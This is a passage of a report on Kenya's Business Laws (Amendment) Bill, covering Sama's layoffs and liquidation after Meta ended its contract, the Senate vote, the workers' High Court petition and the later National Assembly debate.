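On 16 April 2026, Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta was ending a contract. Most of them worked on the contract, which included labelling data for Meta's AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to save the jobs. Alwala, the vice-president who had given evidence in the moderators' case, described the loss as normal for the industry, in which "client programmes evolve".

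Meta blamed Sama, telling the BBC that "they don't meet our standards", as reported in WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). According to GhanaWeb (2026), Meta also said that its work would now involve AI and machine-learning models. In Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Sama said that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and counselling from qualified practitioners.

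The timing suggests another possible reason. In February, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were reviewing intimate footage from the glasses. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story came out, as Ars Technica noted in *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). WeeTracker suggested that the workers might have lost their jobs for speaking out, but Meta could also have decided that Sama was handling private footage badly. Neither company's stated reason had anything to do with the Kenyan lawsuits.

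The Oversight Lab, which Mutemi heads, said that building Kenya's role in AI on outsourcing was "like building a house on sand", as HapaKenya reported. It accused Sama of breaking the Employment Act by telling workers on 16 April to leave the premises by 22 April. Sama said it was following the Act's redundancy rules. The layoffs support the Lab's broader point, since more than a thousand jobs depended on a decision by one client, Meta. Protection from lawsuits would not have obliged Meta to renew the contract.

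In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. This is the most direct evidence so far that litigation can lead to job losses, because the company itself gave lawsuits as a reason for closing. But Sama was explaining its closure to people it owed money, seven months after losing a major contract with Meta, and that loss might have been enough to force it to close.

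The Senate bill would not have protected Sama from those lawsuits, and its liability rule helps workers least when a firm is liquidated, because they have to compete with the firm's other creditors. According to Ngugi, the Oversight Lab complained that month that outsourcing already leaves workers pursuing a contractor, and Sama may soon no longer exist for its workers to pursue.

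## The Senate vote, the workers' petition and the National Assembly

### How the bill passed the Senate

The Senate bill had its first reading, a formality that introduces a bill, on 18 March 2025. Cheruiyot opened the second reading, the debate on a bill's general purpose, on 29 May. Mzalendo dates the second reading to that day, but senators were still debating on 3 June. Cheruiyot replied to them on 11 June and asked the Speaker to postpone the vote. Senators must have approved the second reading by 7 August, because they finished with the bill that day.

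Cheruiyot presented the bill as a way to win outsourcing work from Asia. In a speech that Mzalendo transcribed, apparently the one that opened the debate, he said people in the industry had told him that Kenyans spoke better English than Indians and Filipinos. He argued that Kenya's laws gave multinationals no reason to come. He claimed that outsourcing employed "perhaps 10 to 15 million people" in the Philippines, three to four million in India and at most 100,000 in Kenya.

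His numbers were imprecise. The Senate of Kenya's *The Hansard* (2025), the official record of debates, shows that on 11 June he gave three to four million as a minimum for "those two countries" and said Kenya probably had more than 100,000 outsourcing workers. The industry's own jobs forecast started from about 35,000.

His reply that day did not mention liability, Sama or the moderators. He thanked the senators who had proposed amendments and asked them to file their proposals before the committee stage, when the house considers a bill's clauses, but he did not say what they wanted to change. The outsourcing clauses may have attracted little attention. *State moves new Bill to create conducive business environment* (Nyarangi, 2025) reported Cheruiyot's remarks on work permits, food imports and money sent home by Kenyans abroad, but nothing on outsourcing.

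No amendment reached a vote. *The Hansard* (Senate of Kenya, 2025) for 7 August shows senators voting on five bills in a batch, with 30 seconds for each question. They approved all 24 clauses of the business bill in a single vote, 28–0, and passed the bill 27–0 at its third reading, the final vote. On bills that concern the counties, each of Kenya's 47 county delegations has one vote and a majority of all the delegations must agree, so the bill needed 24 votes. Its supporters included Okiya Omtatah, a senator who made his name by challenging government measures in court.

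Senators voted on the outsourcing clauses together with the rules on housing and counterfeit goods, so the unanimous result is weak evidence of what they thought of the outsourcing clauses. The chair read out the wrong bill number when she announced the committee vote. Soon after the voting ended, a senator complained that the chamber had emptied, and the clerks confirmed that fewer than the required 15 senators remained.

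### Who was consulted

Article 118 of the Constitution requires Parliament to involve the public in its legislative work, and under the Senate's standing orders, its committees invite comments on bills. This bill went to the Standing Committee on Trade, Industrialisation and Tourism, and workers sent it written submissions. The later court dispute was mainly about what the committee did with those submissions.

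Business groups did get to give their views. Cheruiyot reminded the Senate that senators had met the Kenya Private Sector Alliance, a business lobby, in Mombasa the year before, and that the lobby had urged Parliament to update Kenya's laws. The trade ministry held workshops in September 2024, before it announced its draft bill, so they could not replace consultation on the bill's clauses.

### The petition of September 2025

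A month after the vote, the Oversight Lab, which Mutemi heads, and 35 others were asking the High Court to stop the bill. Most of the others were tech workers. Mutura reported that they came from content moderation, ride-hailing, platform work and algorithm training. In *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*, Lawi (2026) wrote that the group also included labour rights advocates and civil society organisations.

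Their main argument was about public participation. They said the trade committee had refused to hear them in person, had largely ignored the written submissions and had never tabled a report on what the public told it. Without such a report, senators and the public cannot easily tell which objections the committee considered or why it rejected them.

The petitioners also accused the Senate of "legislative capture", meaning that technology companies had gained control of the process through lobbying. As evidence, the petitioners cited Ruto's town hall remarks about Sama and the bill's appearance soon after Meta lost its appeal. They argued that the Senate had a greater duty than usual to listen to workers because the companies had already influenced the bill so heavily.

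Cheruiyot's speeches partly support this, since he openly credited business with the proposals. But governments often change laws at an industry's request, and lobbying alone does not make a law unconstitutional. The petitioners' case is stronger when they combine the two complaints and argue that the Senate listened to companies but not to the workers whose claims were at stake.

The petitioners also called the liability rule unjust because it would leave the local contractor solely responsible while the foreign client controlled the tools and benefited from the work. This could support a discrimination claim under Article 27 of the Constitution, which guarantees equal protection of the law, because outsourced workers might have fewer companies to sue than people the same client hired directly. A court would first have to accept the petitioners' disputed reading of section 5A.

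According to Mutura, the petitioners wanted the court to declare that the Senate had passed the bill unconstitutionally. They also wanted a permanent order to stop the Senate from sending it to the National Assembly, the Assembly from debating or passing it, and anyone from presenting it to the president. The bill was still waiting to leave the Senate in early September, but by 7 November it was before the National Assembly.

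The Senate replied that the petition was speculative and that stopping the bill would violate the separation of powers, Wanjiku reported that day. It said the courts could examine the bill if it became law. None of the arguments in Wanjiku's report answered the complaint about consultation. The petitioners had already argued in their petition that the case was ready to be heard because the harm had happened when the Senate excluded them and voted, whatever the National Assembly did next.

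### Why the judge dismissed the case

Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026. Lawi's report gives his reasoning in some detail.

Mwamuye began with the bill's legal status. The National Assembly had not passed it and the president had not signed it, so it bound nobody. Article 165(3)(d) of the Constitution lets the High Court decide whether laws and official acts are constitutional. He held that an unfinished proposal was neither "law" nor "conduct" under that article, so the court had nothing yet to judge.

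He then applied the doctrine of ripeness, under which courts decide actual disputes rather than ones that may arise later. The National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill, so any harm to workers was uncertain.

The separation of powers was another reason not to halt the bill. Kenya has two houses of Parliament partly so that one can correct the other, and a court order would have stopped the National Assembly from correcting the Senate. Mwamuye also cited constitutional avoidance, the principle that a court should not decide a constitutional question if it can resolve the case without doing so.

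On public participation, he said that the workers could still put their views to the National Assembly, and that the court could provide relief "should a violation ultimately occur".

This reasoning deals well with the objections to the bill's contents, but less well with the complaint about the Senate. Article 165 also covers "anything said to be done under the authority of this Constitution", and a completed Senate vote seems to qualify. A hearing in the National Assembly might give workers what they want in practice, but it would not show that the Senate had met its own duty to consult them. Mwamuye had good reason to wait while another house was considering the bill, but the petitioners could fairly say that he had put off answering their strongest point.

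The judge did not decide whether the Senate had consulted the public properly, whether technology companies had captured the process, or whether the outsourcing clauses would prevent workers from suing client companies. He also refused the temporary orders the petitioners had requested, Kinyanjui reported in *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*. The petitioners can bring a new case if the bill becomes law, and because he dismissed this one as premature, his ruling should not prevent them from raising the Senate's conduct again. They do not appear to have appealed.

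### Remote workers and the National Assembly

Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, had sponsored the banking bill of the same name in 2024. In early July 2026 he presented the Senate's bill to his own house. He described clause 10 very differently from its critics, telling members that it would "fully recognise remote workers", especially those in outsourcing and IT-enabled services. According to Capital FM, he argued that the old Employment Act made it hard for companies to take on remote staff because it assumed a letter of appointment, a contract and a physical place of work.

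Clause 10 does mention remote work, so Ichung'wah's description is partly accurate. But he overstated the problem with the current Act, which already accepts oral contracts and does not define an employee by place of work. Remote workers without any contract of service would still gain little from clause 10. His reported remarks did not cover section 5A, which had caused most of the controversy over the bill.

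A week later, two workers' leaders told Spice FM that they wanted clauses 10, 11 and 12 changed (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement and has worked for Uber for 11 years, said the company paid nothing towards his public health insurance or pension. He asked the government to use clause 10 to classify people hired online as employees instead of independent contractors.

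His proposal would go much further than the recognition that Ichung'wah described. A driver for a ride-hailing app does not obviously work in an outsourcing arrangement, and the bill does not specify whether such an app is an "information technology enabled service". Even if the app were one, the company could argue that its drivers had no contract of service. To help drivers, Parliament would probably have to state that people who work through an app are employees unless the company proves otherwise.

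Frida Mwangi, national chairperson of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called it "a good bill" overall but said it neglected people who worked for outsourcing firms and would leave loopholes. This was milder than her union's 2024 comparison with modern slavery. Kipruto's report includes no proposed wording from either leader. To meet their complaint about multinationals, an amendment would need to say that section 5A does not affect a worker's right to sue the client company. That could take a single sentence, and it would be separate from the change Alutalala wanted for gig workers.

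People were still confusing the bill with the 2024 Act, which Ruto had signed 19 months earlier. Kipruto wrote that the bill mainly concerned banking, microfinance and industrial regulation, which are the subjects of that act.

### What has happened since July

The bill was at its second reading when the National Assembly went into recess, and members were due to resume the debate on 28 July 2026. No vote appears to have been reported since. A copy of Mzalendo's bill tracker from 21 November shows no presidential assent, but Mzalendo had last updated the page on 3 July, so this is weak evidence about the months in between.

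Ruto signed six bills on 26 November, but Capital FM reported that all of them were National Assembly bills, so the Senate's business bill was not among them. It most likely remains before the National Assembly. It could still pass despite the delay, since one of the six signed bills, on workplace facilities for breastfeeding mothers, also dated from 2024.

If members approve the second reading, they will consider the clauses in committee and then hold a third reading. According to its memorandum, the bill concerns the counties, so the Constitution requires both houses to agree on it.

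| National Assembly's decision | What follows |
|---|---|
| Passes the bill unchanged | The Speaker of the Senate sends it to the president within seven days |
| Passes it with amendments | The Senate votes on the amended bill, which goes to the president if senators accept it and to a mediation committee if they do not |
| Rejects it | The bill goes to a mediation committee |

A mediation committee has equal numbers of members from each house and 30 days to agree on a text. Both houses must then approve that text without changing it. If the committee cannot agree, or either house rejects its text, the bill fails. An amendment protecting workers' right to sue client companies would therefore need the Senate's consent, and senators have already passed the clauses once without that protection.

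The president has 14 days to sign a bill or return it with objections, which Parliament can override with a two-thirds vote in each house. If he does neither, the bill becomes law. This bill sets no starting date, so it would take effect 14 days after its publication in the Kenya Gazette. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament's term ends, and Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027.

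If the bill is enacted, opponents could also use its memorandum to challenge it in court. In the memorandum, Cheruiyot wrote that the bill might require extra public spending and was "therefore a money Bill". Under Article 109 of the Constitution, a money bill may be introduced only in the National Assembly, and this one began in the Senate. The label may be a mistake, since Article 114 defines a money bill as one that deals with matters such as taxes, public borrowing and charges on public funds, and most of this bill regulates private business. A court would probably look at the clauses rather than the label, but the government would have to explain why the bill's sponsor called it a money bill.
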